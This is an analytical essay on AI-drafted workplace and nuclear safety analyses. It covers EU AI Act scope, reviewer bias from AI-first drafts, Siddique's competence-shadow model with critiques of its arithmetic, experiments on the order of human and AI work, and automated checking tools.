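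Article 26 would not cover even AI built into the press. The July amendment moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. The articles that the EU specified these requirements must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26. The manufacturer would have to design the AI so that people could oversee it, but neither the AI Act nor the added requirements would oblige the factory to assign anyone to do so.

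The other route to high-risk status is the Act's list of uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain how the Commission intends to apply the Act. The list covers specific uses in eight areas, such as education, law enforcement and employment. It is exhaustive, and drafting a risk assessment is not on it. For the employment entries, DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* identifies the main issue as whether the system materially influences decisions about employment, such as which candidates advance, whereas a hazard study assesses a machine or a process rather than a worker.

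Critical infrastructure is a closer match. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold. First, the provider must intend the system as a safety component. Second, the system must be used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or a utility that supplies electricity, heating, gas or water. Third, the organisation using it must be one the government has designated as a critical entity. The press factory does not meet the second or third condition.

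A designated gas supplier might instead use a chatbot to prepare a HAZOP of a pressure-reducing station. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest that this would usually fall outside too. The document excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. It also excludes AI that lets staff consult a technical guide for network maintenance, which is similar to pasting a manual into a chatbot.

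Other examples make the boundary less certain. A live translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because drivers and controllers need to understand each other, so software that handles only language can qualify. AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports shutdown decisions, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. Companies would probably struggle to distinguish these two uses reliably. The explanation that the excluded tools merely inform a human decision also seems to conflict with the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk.

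A general chatbot could still count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, such as sifting job applications. The European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Read literally, Article 26 would then apply to every deployer of that chatbot, including the press factory.

This would regulate hazard studies by accident. A provider could avoid it by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, although a line in the terms of service would not be enough if its marketing promoted those uses. The overseer would also supervise the AI system according to the provider's instructions, which will not cover a one-way valve on a particular press. Article 4, the weakest of the three articles, is therefore the only one that clearly applies to most employers who draft safety documents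 with a chatbot.

The Commission could close the gap, because it can add uses to the list under certain conditions. But a rule that applies only when AI is used would work only if somebody recorded that AI had written the draft, and staff often use unofficial tools. A rule based on the danger of the job would avoid this problem. It could require a named person who knows the machine to approve every lockout procedure, whether a person or AI wrote it. The drug regulation that FDA applied to Purolea works roughly this way. The case for named owners is therefore stronger than the case for AI-specific rules, at least for catching errors in documents.

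### The objection that rules produce paper

Many people in safety work would expect a new rule to produce a new form and little else. Researchers call the result "safety clutter". *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), following earlier work by Rae and colleagues, defines it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but do not make the work itself safer. A typical example is a form that nobody reads after it is filled in.

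Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including contractors, clients, regulators and three union representatives. One union representative described 32-page method statements, which set out how to do high-risk work safely, and could not remember much after the first few pages. An employer representative said nobody read one firm's statements of 60 to 90 pages, so the firm added a short risk-assessment card for workers to complete, covering the same hazards. One contractor dealt with four or five external auditors a year, each with different views about what the safety system should contain.

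A law on AI review could also become a box-ticking exercise. The factory would add a box marked "AI output reviewed by a competent person", someone would tick it, and an auditor would later confirm that it was ticked. AI makes this worse because it can produce a 60-page method statement as easily as a two-page one.

The research gives stronger support to the claim that clutter is common than to the claim that rules make work less safe. The interviews record opinions, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove the supposed clutter. Some of it may protect people. Construction companies and a safety software firm helped fund the research, and contractors made up half of the organisations interviewed. However, the complaints about long documents came from a union representative and an employers' representative.

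Supporters of named owners can reply that an owner is a person with a job to do, not another form. This is a good reply but not a sufficient one, because the definition of clutter includes roles. The role of "AI owner" is clutter if it is added to a safety manager's existing duties with no extra hours and no power to refuse a draft.

The owner's authority matters more than the title. The site in the earlier example has sixty AI-drafted analyses a month and time to check only ten at the workplace. An owner with the authority to refuse could issue only those ten, leaving the crew with fewer analyses than before the rule, while an owner without it would sign all sixty. In either case the site could give an inspector the name of a trained person, so the inspector would also need to ask how many drafts that person had sent back.

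## The view that reviewing an AI draft is the wrong kind of check

A reviewer with the training, time and power to reject an AI draft will usually begin by reading it. Some safety researchers think this is a mistake. They believe reviewers who start with the draft mostly look for faults in what it contains, and would find more hazards if they started at the machine and looked for ways it could hurt someone.

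In *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026), Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer at the University of York, argues that hazard analysis is valuable because people discover things about a system while they do it. They also produce hazard lists and fault trees (diagrams of how small failures combine into an accident), but he writes that "those artefacts are not the point". Nobody can tell from the document alone how much its makers learned. A supervisor who writes a lockout procedure by following the pipes on the hydraulic press will come across the accumulator, and will remember it the next time a hose leaks.

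Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US research centre, raises a similar worry about nuclear regulators in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026). Stein argues that reviewers who see AI output before forming their own judgment search less widely for other explanations. Stein recommends structured independent verification and regular exercises in which staff review documents without AI, but acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited because little of this AI use has begun.

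The most detailed version of the argument is mathematical and appears in *The Competence Shadow*, by Umair Siddique (2026), an independent researcher in Ottawa. Siddique describes how an AI-written analysis narrows its reader's thinking, an effect the paper calls the competence shadow. Siddique is less concerned with errors in the draft than with "what it prevents from being considered".

### Five kinds of competence

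Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five parts:

- Domain knowledge is an understanding of how the system works and how failures spread through it.
- Standards expertise covers the relevant safety standards and approval procedures.
- Operational experience comes from repairing systems, investigating incidents and seeing how things fail in practice.
- Contextual understanding means recognising that the same failure can be trivial in one place and deadly in another.
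- Judgment is the ability to estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, which people develop by comparing their past predictions with what happened.

A compliance specialist may know a standard by heart but not recognise a new kind of failure. Siddique thinks few people are strong in all five, so a good analysis usually needs several people with different backgrounds.

On this account, language models are most useful for work that depends on standards and documents, and least useful for work that depends on experience, context and judgment. Siddique argues that giving them more documents would not fix most of this weakness, because people acquire these abilities by living with the consequences of their predictions. The press example only partly supports this argument, because a photograph or a maintenance log might have been enough for the model to include the accumulator in the draft.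 Knowing that a tired fitter will trust a gauge that reads zero is closer to what Siddique means.

Siddique also doubts that anyone can test an AI system's safety analyses as they would test its computer code. The right answer depends on the setting. For example, an unexpected arm movement by a robot is a minor matter in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees of the same system. Before the system goes into use, nobody can confirm that a list of its hazards is complete.

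### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique describes four ways that starting from a draft reduces what a person finds. One is framing. The lockout draft describes the press as an electrical hazard, with a disconnect, a voltage and a start button. A reader will readily think of other electrical hazards, such as a second power supply, but is less likely to think of oil under pressure.

The draft also takes up reviewers' attention, because they can see their progress when checking seven written steps, but not during an open-ended search for missing hazards. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on what the draft contains and the rest on what it might have left out.

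When a reviewer does think of a hazard that the AI system did not mention, they doubt themselves, whereas a hazard that also appears in the draft feels confirmed. The reviewer may drop the new hazard, particularly if raising it would delay the job.

Fourth, managers see a draft appear in minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis. The finished document looks as good as before, so they have no reason to restore the time and may cut it again.

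Siddique gives each effect a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the person's ability to find further hazards remains. Framing leaves 0.8, attention 0.3 and self-doubt 0.7. Siddique multiplies them because each one acts on what the others have left:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

The time factor is 0.6, as when a manager cuts the time for an analysis from 40 hours to 24. Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. They are informed guesses based on research into automation bias and studies of office work with AI.

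### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares four arrangements and measures the quality of each by the share of safety-critical issues that the finished analysis identifies. In the examples, a person working alone finds 85% of the issues and the AI system finds 65%.

In the AI-first arrangement, the AI system writes the analysis and a person reviews it. According to Siddique, this is how most organisations use AI for safety analysis, and most researchers who build such tools simply take it for granted. Writing H for the share that the person finds alone and A for the share that the AI system finds, the formula for one reviewer is:

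quality = A + (1 − A) × shadow factor × time factor × H

The reviewer keeps everything that the AI system got right, which is 0.65 of the issues. An unhurried reviewer whom the draft did not influence would find 0.85 of the remaining 0.35, for a total of 0.95. Siddique's reviewer finds only 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.086 of that remainder, or about one missing issue in twelve:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

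The AI system and the reviewer together therefore find less than the reviewer would have alone. Most of the loss comes from attention. With framing alone the result would be 0.89, and adding the attention factor lowers it to 0.72.

In Siddique's second arrangement, several people and the AI system each analyse the job without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst combines their lists of issues. Siddique assumes that 12% of issues lie in blind spots that everyone shares. Three people and the AI system find nearly all the rest, so the share of all issues found is 0.88.

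People can also do the analysis themselves and use AI only for clerical work, such as formatting, filling in templates and cross-checking against standards. Siddique puts this at 0.84, slightly below the 0.85 for unaided work, because some clerical tasks affect the content. For example, an AI system that enters "electricity" in a template's "energy sources" box has made a safety decision. If such mistakes became five times as likely, the formula would give 0.79.

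In the human-first arrangement, one person completes an analysis and then asks the AI system what is missing. The person has already found 0.85. The AI system could find 0.65 of the remaining 0.15, but Siddique takes off 30% because it tends to follow the person's list, and another 30% because the person rejects some good suggestions:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

### Problems with the numbers

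Siddique calculates how good the AI system would have to be for AI-first work to match an unaided person, and reports the answer as 0.74. The paper's formula gives 0.836 with the same values. With an AI system at 0.74, the AI-first formula gives 0.76, well short of the unaided person's 0.85. A safety manager who relied on the reported figure could approve an arrangement that, by the paper's own reasoning, makes the analysis worse.

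The comparison between the arrangements is also uneven. Siddique's AI-first example has one reviewer with 40% less time, the separate analyses have three people with no time cut in the formula, and the human-first example has one person with all the time they need. The two right-hand columns below, which are not in the paper, apply the paper's formulas to one person in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Siddique's result | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
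|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI first | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Separate analyses | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AI for clerical work only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Human first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

With full time, AI-first work is still clearly the worst, so the time cut does not explain its poor result. Siddique acknowledges that time pressure affects the person's initial analysis in human-first work, but leaves this effect out of the formula. When the effect is included, any time cut of more than about 8% takes the human-first result below the 0.85 for unaided work. Human-first work stays ahead of AI-first work until the cut reaches about 37%, and is slightly behind it at 40%.

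Siddique could reply that managers are less likely to cut the time when a person visibly does the analysis. The paper makes this argument for separate analyses, where it expects managers to cut the time by about 15% instead of 40%. That seems plausible, but a 15% cut would still leave human-first work at 0.81. A manager who knows the AI system will look for gaps afterwards also has an excuse to hurry the person who goes first.

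The AI-first row hardly changes between the last two columns. In Siddique's model, the reviewer adds so little that cutting their time by 40% worsens the result by only two points. If that is right, a manager who cuts the time will see no harm from the cut, because the harm came earlier, when everyone agreed to start from the draft.

Three people also find more than one person does in any arrangement. With three reviewers instead of one, the AI-first formula gives 0.73, so the extra people account for about a quarter of the 20-point gap between AI-first work and separate analyses. Even 0.73 is probably too high, because it assumes that the reviewers search independently when all three have read the same draft. Three people working separately would reach 0.878 without AI and 0.879 with it. Siddique's figure for separate analyses therefore supports using more analysts, but gives an employer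 almost no basis for deciding whether to add AI.

Another problem is that one person and a separate AI system score 0.84 together, less than the person's 0.85 alone. The combined list includes everything the person found, so it cannot be worse. The score is lower because Siddique subtracts the shared blind spots in this formula but not in the others. By the same formula, a person with no AI would score 0.78, so adding a separate AI analysis helps.

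Some of the simplifications matter more than the arithmetic. Siddique treats a 40% cut in time as a 40% loss of ability. People usually find the obvious hazards early, so they would probably miss fewer hazards than that implies, though the accumulator could be one of them. The formulas count every issue equally, so a trailing cable counts as much as a vessel at 200 bar. They leave out false hazards, which someone has to read and reject. They also treat the hazards the AI system misses as no harder for a person to find than any others, but the accumulator is harder to find for a reviewer at a desk.

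The conclusion about AI-first work doesn't depend on Siddique's exact values, though. With a person at 0.85 and an AI system at 0.65, AI-first work is worse than the person alone unless the reviewer keeps at least 67% of their ability to find what the draft omits. Siddique assumes 10% after the time cut, so the real figure could be several times higher and AI-first work would still be worse. The conclusion does require the AI system to be worse than the person, because by Siddique's formula AI-first work never lowers quality when the AI system finds at least as much as the person would alone.

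### Experiments on the order of work

No one appears to have tested Siddique's model on safety engineers. The closest experiment comes from software, where developers review one another's code for faults before using it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers short programs with planted faults. Each developer reviewed one program from scratch and another starting from a review by GPT-4.

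The GPT-4 reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without AI. If they had also found half of the faults GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71%. They kept 89% of the issues in the GPT-4 reviews, many of them minor, and mostly commented on the lines of code those issues concerned. Developers working without AI commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from an AI review.

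These results allow a rough estimate of the shadow. To raise the share of faults found from 42% to 50%, developers needed to find only about 14% of those GPT-4 had missed, whereas they found about 50% of faults when working alone. They kept about 0.28 of their ability, compared with Siddique's guess of 0.168 before any time cut. The estimate mixes an average with a median, and it overstates the shadow if the faults GPT-4 missed were also harder for people, but it suggests that Siddique's guess is not absurd. The study shows that AI-first work was no better than working without AI at finding the planted faults, but not that it was worse. Tufano and colleagues recommend using AI reviews as a further check after people have finished their own.

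Framing also occurs outside engineering. *Timing Matters* (2025) describes a writing experiment with 60 people. Those who used a language model from the start produced ideas closer to the model's than those who first thought alone did. They also produced fewer ideas, an average of 3.9 compared with 5.6, although that difference could be due to chance.

A medical trial gives the view less support. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) asked 70 US doctors to diagnose patients from written cases. Some saw an analysis by a customised GPT-4 first, while others answered before seeing it and could then revise their answers. Doctors who saw the AI analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first ended at 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small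 to detect a difference of much less than ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

The trial doesn't contradict Siddique's formulas. The AI system alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors, and the formulas predict no harm from AI-first work in that situation. The doctors also worked from the same written case as the AI system and could not examine the patient, so they lacked the kind of first-hand knowledge that the maintenance worker who has seen the press would have. The order of work may matter more in a hazard analysis that depends on walking around the plant.

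Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer can influence the AI system's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI system's analysis 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Telling the system to disregard the doctor's answer did not always work. This supports Siddique's deduction for an AI system that follows the person's list. A supervisor who gives a chatbot a list of electrical hazards and asks what is missing may get back more electrical hazards. It would be better to give the AI system the job description without the list, then compare its answer with the list. If that removed the effect completely, Siddique's human-first result would rise from 0.90 to 0.92.

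There is little evidence that delaying an AI system's answer teaches people to check better. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 US adults practised judging health claims. One group saw the AI system's answer first and another saw the evidence first. About eight days later, when both groups judged new claims without AI, the evidence-first group did no better and possibly slightly worse. The AI answers in the practice session were always correct, so the study cannot show which order helps people catch a wrong answer.

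Current AI systems are much better than GPT-4 and would probably find more than 42% of the planted faults. The case against AI-first work gets weaker as that share rises. But a better AI system would not help with hazards missing from all the information it can access, and those are the hazards for which an employer most needs someone to start from the plant itself rather than from an AI draft.

### The cost of starting from the plant

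Employers use AI drafts because they are quick, and separate analyses use up much of the time saved. Suppose three people each spend two hours analyzing a job before a lead analyst combines their lists. The reviewer in the earlier example could check ten job hazard analyses in twenty hours. The same twenty hours would cover separate analyses of only three jobs, with two hours left to combine the lists.

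Combining the lists also takes work. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the people's comments, which suggests that a separate AI analysis can add something. But only about 40% of the extra problems it raised were meaningful, so someone would have had to read them all and discard the rest.

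Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built an assistant for hazard analysis and tried it on a small manufacturing example. Using the assistant took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but the resulting list was less complete than the experts' own. An employer may accept that for a low-risk job, and a small firm may have no expert workshop to compare it with. Siddique's baseline of a person at 0.85 is the wrong comparison if the alternative to an AI draft is no analysis at all.

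People also tend to prefer starting from the AI. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, where developers could have an AI review upfront or ask for help as they went. They generally preferred the upfront review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Who Goes First?* (2022) reports an experiment that compared showing 19 veterinary radiologists the AI result immediately with making them record a provisional decision first. It concluded that AI may help most when it interrupts people's thinking least. A rule that makes reviewers wait for the draft could be unpopular, and some would open it early.

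Still, AI-first work may save less time than it appears to. Developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues averaged 56 minutes when they started from an AI review and 42 when they started without one. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of a saving. Even when the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted fault, developers took 57 minutes, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. When an AI-first review is quick, it is probably mainly because the reviewer skipped that checking.

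To limit the extra work, Siddique proposes choosing an arrangement for each task instead of one for the whole company. At the press factory, AI could draft the low-risk documents and format the tables for everything else. For the lockout procedure, the maintenance worker could list every energy source on the press before anyone opened the AI system. That might take ten minutes, and the list would have included the accumulator. Nobody seems to have tested such a short version on safety documents, but it takes so little time that an employer could reasonably try it without waiting for a trial.

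### Assessing the workflow as well as the tool

Companies in some industries have to show that a software tool is reliable enough for safety work before they use it, a process called tool qualification. Siddique thinks this is insufficient for AI, because the same tool can improve an analysis or make it worse depending on whether the person or the AI goes first. The standards treat an output as correct or incorrect and require companies to assess whether people would catch the errors. But a list of real hazards that omits one contains no incorrect statement, and it can stop the reader from looking further. Siddique wants companies to qualify the whole workflow, which includes the tool, the people, the order of work and the time allowed.

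Siddique applies this criticism to existing standards and to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a draft specification on AI and functional safety. It may still be possible to change the draft. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies responsible for it, closed comments on one part, a collection of examples, on 11 April 2026, when that part was still a committee draft.

Siddique proposes three questions for independent assessors, who certify that a safety analysis is adequate. They should ask which arrangement the company used for each task, whether the AI system was good enough if it went first, and how many of the findings came from AI with only light editing by a person. An assessor can answer the first and third if the company keeps records. The second is much harder because the assessor would need to know what share of all hazards the system finds, and Siddique argues elsewhere in the paper that nobody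 can know all the hazards in advance.

A company could avoid this problem by testing the workflow on a machine whose hazards it already knows, perhaps from past accidents. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) argues that such tests should compare the person using AI with both the person alone and the AI system alone. In melanoma data that the paper reanalysed, clinicians with AI support did better than clinicians without it, but slightly worse than the AI system alone. On a coding benchmark, people working with an AI agent solved 31% of the tasks, people alone solved 19%, and the agent alone solved less than 1%. A company that made only one of the comparisons could miss that the person or the AI system does better alone.

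Such a test shows how well a workflow can perform, but an assessor also has to know whether staff followed it on an ordinary day. Siddique points out that the finished document will not show this. The assessor at the press factory would need other evidence, such as the maintenance worker's list of energy sources, dated before the supervisor asked for the draft.

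## The view that software should do more of the checking

Careful workflows take people's time, and people still make mistakes in them. Some engineers and toolmakers therefore want software to do more of the checking. They would generally leave the final decision to a human reviewer, but have programs search every draft for gaps, invented references and unsupported claims before the reviewer sees it.

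### Why people alone may not be enough

Human reviewers miss many faults. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working without AI found only half of the planted ones. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, also say that disagreement among experts is common in safety analysis and want researchers to record it, though they give no figures. If two competent teams would list different hazards for the same press, one reviewer's signature is weaker evidence than it seems.

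The volume of documents is also a problem. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, set out a plan for testing AI at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. They give the example of an application from the reactor developer NuScale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial reactors, spent over 250,000 staff hours on it and evaluated about two million pages. That is roughly seven and a half minutes a page, including any time for calculations and meetings. A program can apply the same checks to every page.

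Models also keep improving. A company that has built its checks into software can switch to a better model in an afternoon, whereas a new reviewer needs years of experience.

### How automated checking works

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe an unusually complete design. Their tool uses a language model to carry out Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats a system as a set of controllers, human or mechanical, that take control actions. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, then asks how each action could be unsafe. STPA recognises four ways. For a fitter who has to open the bleed valve on the press's accumulator, they might be:

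- The fitter does not open the valve.
- The fitter opens it in unsafe conditions, such as while the pump is running.
- The fitter opens it too late, after loosening the hose.
- The fitter closes it too soon, before the oil has drained.

The language model proposes the losses, hazards, controllers and actions. Ordinary code then creates a blank for every combination of controller, action and type of failure. The model has to fill each blank with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies, so it can't skip a type of failure for any action on the list. Each unsafe action then gets a blank for a safety constraint, a rule meant to prevent it.

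Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to AI safety tools themselves, treating the language model, the checking code and the engineer as the controllers. The hazards included someone emailing a report with unresolved errors and someone altering a system description to steer the analysis. The researchers derived 29 rules from these hazards. The model receives 21 of them as instructions, such as not to invent standards and to list what the analysis may have missed. The other eight apply to the system around the model and include a requirement to log every call to it.

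The draft then goes through three kinds of check. Eight small programs, called validators, look for problems with its form. They flag standards that are not on a reference list, statements with no confidence level, and vague words such as "adequate" or "timely".

The tool can also run the same description through several models and compare their answers. Tetteh and colleagues call this voting, although the tool does not treat the majority answer as true. The code matches two items if they share more than 0.4 of their combined distinct words, ignoring minor words. "Fitter loosens hose while accumulator is pressurised" and "Technician loosens hose before accumulator is drained" share three words out of seven, or 0.43, so they match. "Maintenance worker opens live hydraulic line" describes the same danger but shares no words with either, so it counts as a disagreement. When the researchers compared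 items by meaning instead, match rates rose by 43 to 61 percentage points, so many of the disagreements an engineer would have to read are only differences in wording.

The last check is an export gate. If the validators find errors, the tool does not produce a PDF or email the report until the engineer types a justification, which it records. It accepts any non-empty justification, even "urgent". The tool always produces a plain-text version so that the engineer can repair the analysis, and someone in a hurry could presumably forward that instead.

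### What the tests measured

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as invented citations and overconfidence, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average rose from 1.03 with no instructions to 1.85 with the 21 instructions. With a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the average was 1.05, so the improvement came from the specific instructions.

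The result does not show that the tool finds more hazards. The researchers wrote both the instructions and the scoring rubric, and no practising safety engineers scored the answers independently. The improvement came from the instructions alone. The researchers did not test the voting or the export gate, so the result does not show how many dangerous errors these would stop.

In a separate trial, models from five vendors analysed an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions they listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. Nobody established how many were correct or what the models had missed. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need an hour and a half for the shorter list and about six hours for the longer one, so a more thorough tool can make the volume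 problem worse.

One vendor's model stopped partway through eight answers. The tool recorded these as "not applicable" and logged the failures, so a reader who did not open the log could mistake a software fault for a judgment that there was no hazard.

### Tying each statement to its evidence

Gangopadhyay and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found that 38 relied mainly on well-written prompts. When a tool built this way identifies a hazard, a reviewer cannot easily tell where it came from.

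Their framework for medical devices would attach a record to each statement. For example, the AI system might propose that a late alarm on an infusion pump could leave a patient without enough medicine. The record would link this statement to the software requirement for alarm timing, an earlier hazard analysis, a test result and a complaint about a slow alarm. It would also list assumptions, such as that nurses rely on the alarm, and flag weak evidence or possible duplicates. An expert would then accept, edit or reject the statement and give a reason. If the manufacturer changed the alarm software, the links would show which statements needed another review.

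For the press, this method would probably catch the wrong voltage if the document store included the equipment register. It might even identify the accumulator from an old invoice or maintenance log.

A link to a real page can still mislead, because the tool may have misread it. *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, a study of applications to raise a reactor's permitted output, shows that tools that search documents before answering can fail in five ways. They can retrieve the wrong passage, misread the right one, rely on outside knowledge, invent something or refuse to answer. Gangopadhyay and colleagues accept that their automated checks "cannot prove correctness". They have not yet compared the full framework with simpler tools, but plan to do so on medical devices, using experts' own analyses as a baseline.

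### AI-drafted nuclear licensing documents

The US nuclear industry is already trying AI drafting. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced in July that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate safety reports for licence applications. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), a case study with the same title as the plan, describes the first results. The tool used GPT-4o to draft one chapter about a test facility in Idaho that would house a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor.

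Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter and estimated that it would halve the time needed compared with writing by hand. Nobody timed the two methods. The case study later calls the saving "demonstrated", which is too strong for an estimate.

The tool had AI agents for reviewing text, but the chapter still reached the analysts with leftover prompts and fragments of the agents' conversations. The chapter also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor. One section gave a leak-rate limit of 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, although the design document gave 5,500. A feature for validating the whole document was not working at the time. The leak-rate error partly supports the case for automated checks, because no source contained the figure 10,500 and a simple program could have flagged it.

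The Department of Energy (2026) reported that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, converted an existing preliminary safety analysis into a 208-page part of an NRC application in one day. A team normally takes four to six weeks. An expert evaluated the output, and the department praised its "quality, rigor, and depth".

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the reviewer considered it consistent with a "Revision 0" document, or first version. Gordian also had trouble distinguishing safety limits from normal operating ranges. That mistake could be serious, and a citation check might miss it because both numbers can appear in the source. Neither account includes how long the expert's review took, so the time saved on the whole job is unknown.

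The Department of Energy plans an AI reviewing agent that will compare drafts with NRC guidance. The NRC also uses AI. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, said the technology was shortening its reviews. AI could soon help to write an application, check it before submission and review it afterwards, perhaps with closely related models at each stage.

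The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the AI industry, opposes all of this. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even minute errors could be catastrophic. Part of its evidence is a 2024 paper on how well models answer short factual questions, which is a poor guide to how well current models work from source documents.

Sofia Guerra, who wrote the institute's main report on the subject with Heidy Khlaaf, makes a stronger argument. She says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that nuclear energy is safe partly "because we spend a lot of time doing the licensing" and learning from failures. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) likewise credits the industry's safety record to its practices and regulations. If so, engineers would have learned about the reactor during some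 of the weeks that Gordian saves, much as Alexander argues for hazard analysis in general. The Department of Energy's principle that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate" keeps experts involved, but they may know the design less well when they validate the document.

### Form, site knowledge and shared blind spots

A validator can pass a dangerous instruction. "The fitter shall confirm that the panel gauge reads zero before loosening the hose" should pass the wording checks because it names a responsible person and a measurable condition. On this press, following it could injure someone, because the gauge is on the wrong side of the one-way valve. "The fitter shall ensure adequate release of all stored pressure" would fail for vagueness, although it might make the fitter think about the accumulator.

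Toolmakers can reply that a different model should check the first one's work. How much this helps depends on how many of the same hazards both models miss. Suppose each of two models misses 30% of hazards. If their misses are independent, 9% of hazards escape both, but if they miss the same hazards, the second model catches nothing that the first one missed.

Tetteh and colleagues provide limited evidence on this. They had four models from three companies analyse the tool itself, then used a keyword search to count how many of the 29 rules each analysis reflected. Claude Sonnet 4 alone covered 25, and the other three models added none. The keyword search is a crude measure, and the models may have found different hazards under the same rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that more models mean wider coverage.

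All the models also worked from the same description. When the researchers shortened it to 66 words and left out the voting system, the analysis did not produce the rule about voting. The analysis would also miss the accumulator if the description left it out. Giving the second model different information, such as photographs and maintenance logs, would probably help more than choosing a different vendor. Another reason for caution is that slight changes to a prompt could produce wrong answers about nuclear documents, even though leading models reached accuracies as high as 100% (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026).

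A clean result from the software can also make people less watchful. Stein warns that when a tool flags nothing, reviewers may take that as evidence that no problem exists. Requiring a second person to sign off may not solve this, because in an experiment Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag.

The law is a weaker objection to automated checking than it first appears, because the employer keeps the legal duty even when software does the checking. Employers already rely on pressure gauges, which cannot hold that duty either. The export gate could even help by recording why someone overrode a warning. But software has no personal stake in the answer. Stein cites research in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automation, while following a procedure did not give the same protection.

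### Judging the software by results

Some supporters prefer to judge these tools by their results at work rather than by how they reason. Shah (2026), in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, recommends measuring whether reports lead to action, whether companies fix problems faster and whether safety teams spend more time in the field. The last measure is especially useful because it shows whether teams spend the hours saved at a desk with the equipment.

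These measures still cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has reported. Accident rates could, but too slowly. If a faulty lockout procedure injured someone once in a thousand uses and the factory used it twice a year to replace a hose, the first injury would take 500 years on average. Testing the software on machines whose hazards the company already knows would show much sooner whether it misses any.

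Even software that passed such a test would not by itself close the gap between the number of drafts and the number reviewers can check. Suppose it cut the time that the reviewer in the earlier example spends on each job hazard analysis from two hours to an hour and a half. In twenty hours a month, the reviewer could then check thirteen documents instead of ten, still far short of sixty.

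## How accurate and complete AI-generated safety analyses are

The time a reviewer needs depends partly on how many errors a draft contains, and the four views rest on different guesses about that number. Siddique's calculations, for instance, assume that the AI system finds 65% of the safety-critical issues, which is an illustrative value, not a measured one. Researchers have tested AI-written hazard analyses since 2023, but many of the best-known scores are for models from 2023 and 2024. Most of these scores also measure errors in what a draft says, not omissions, because omissions are much harder to count.

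### One row of a HAZOP

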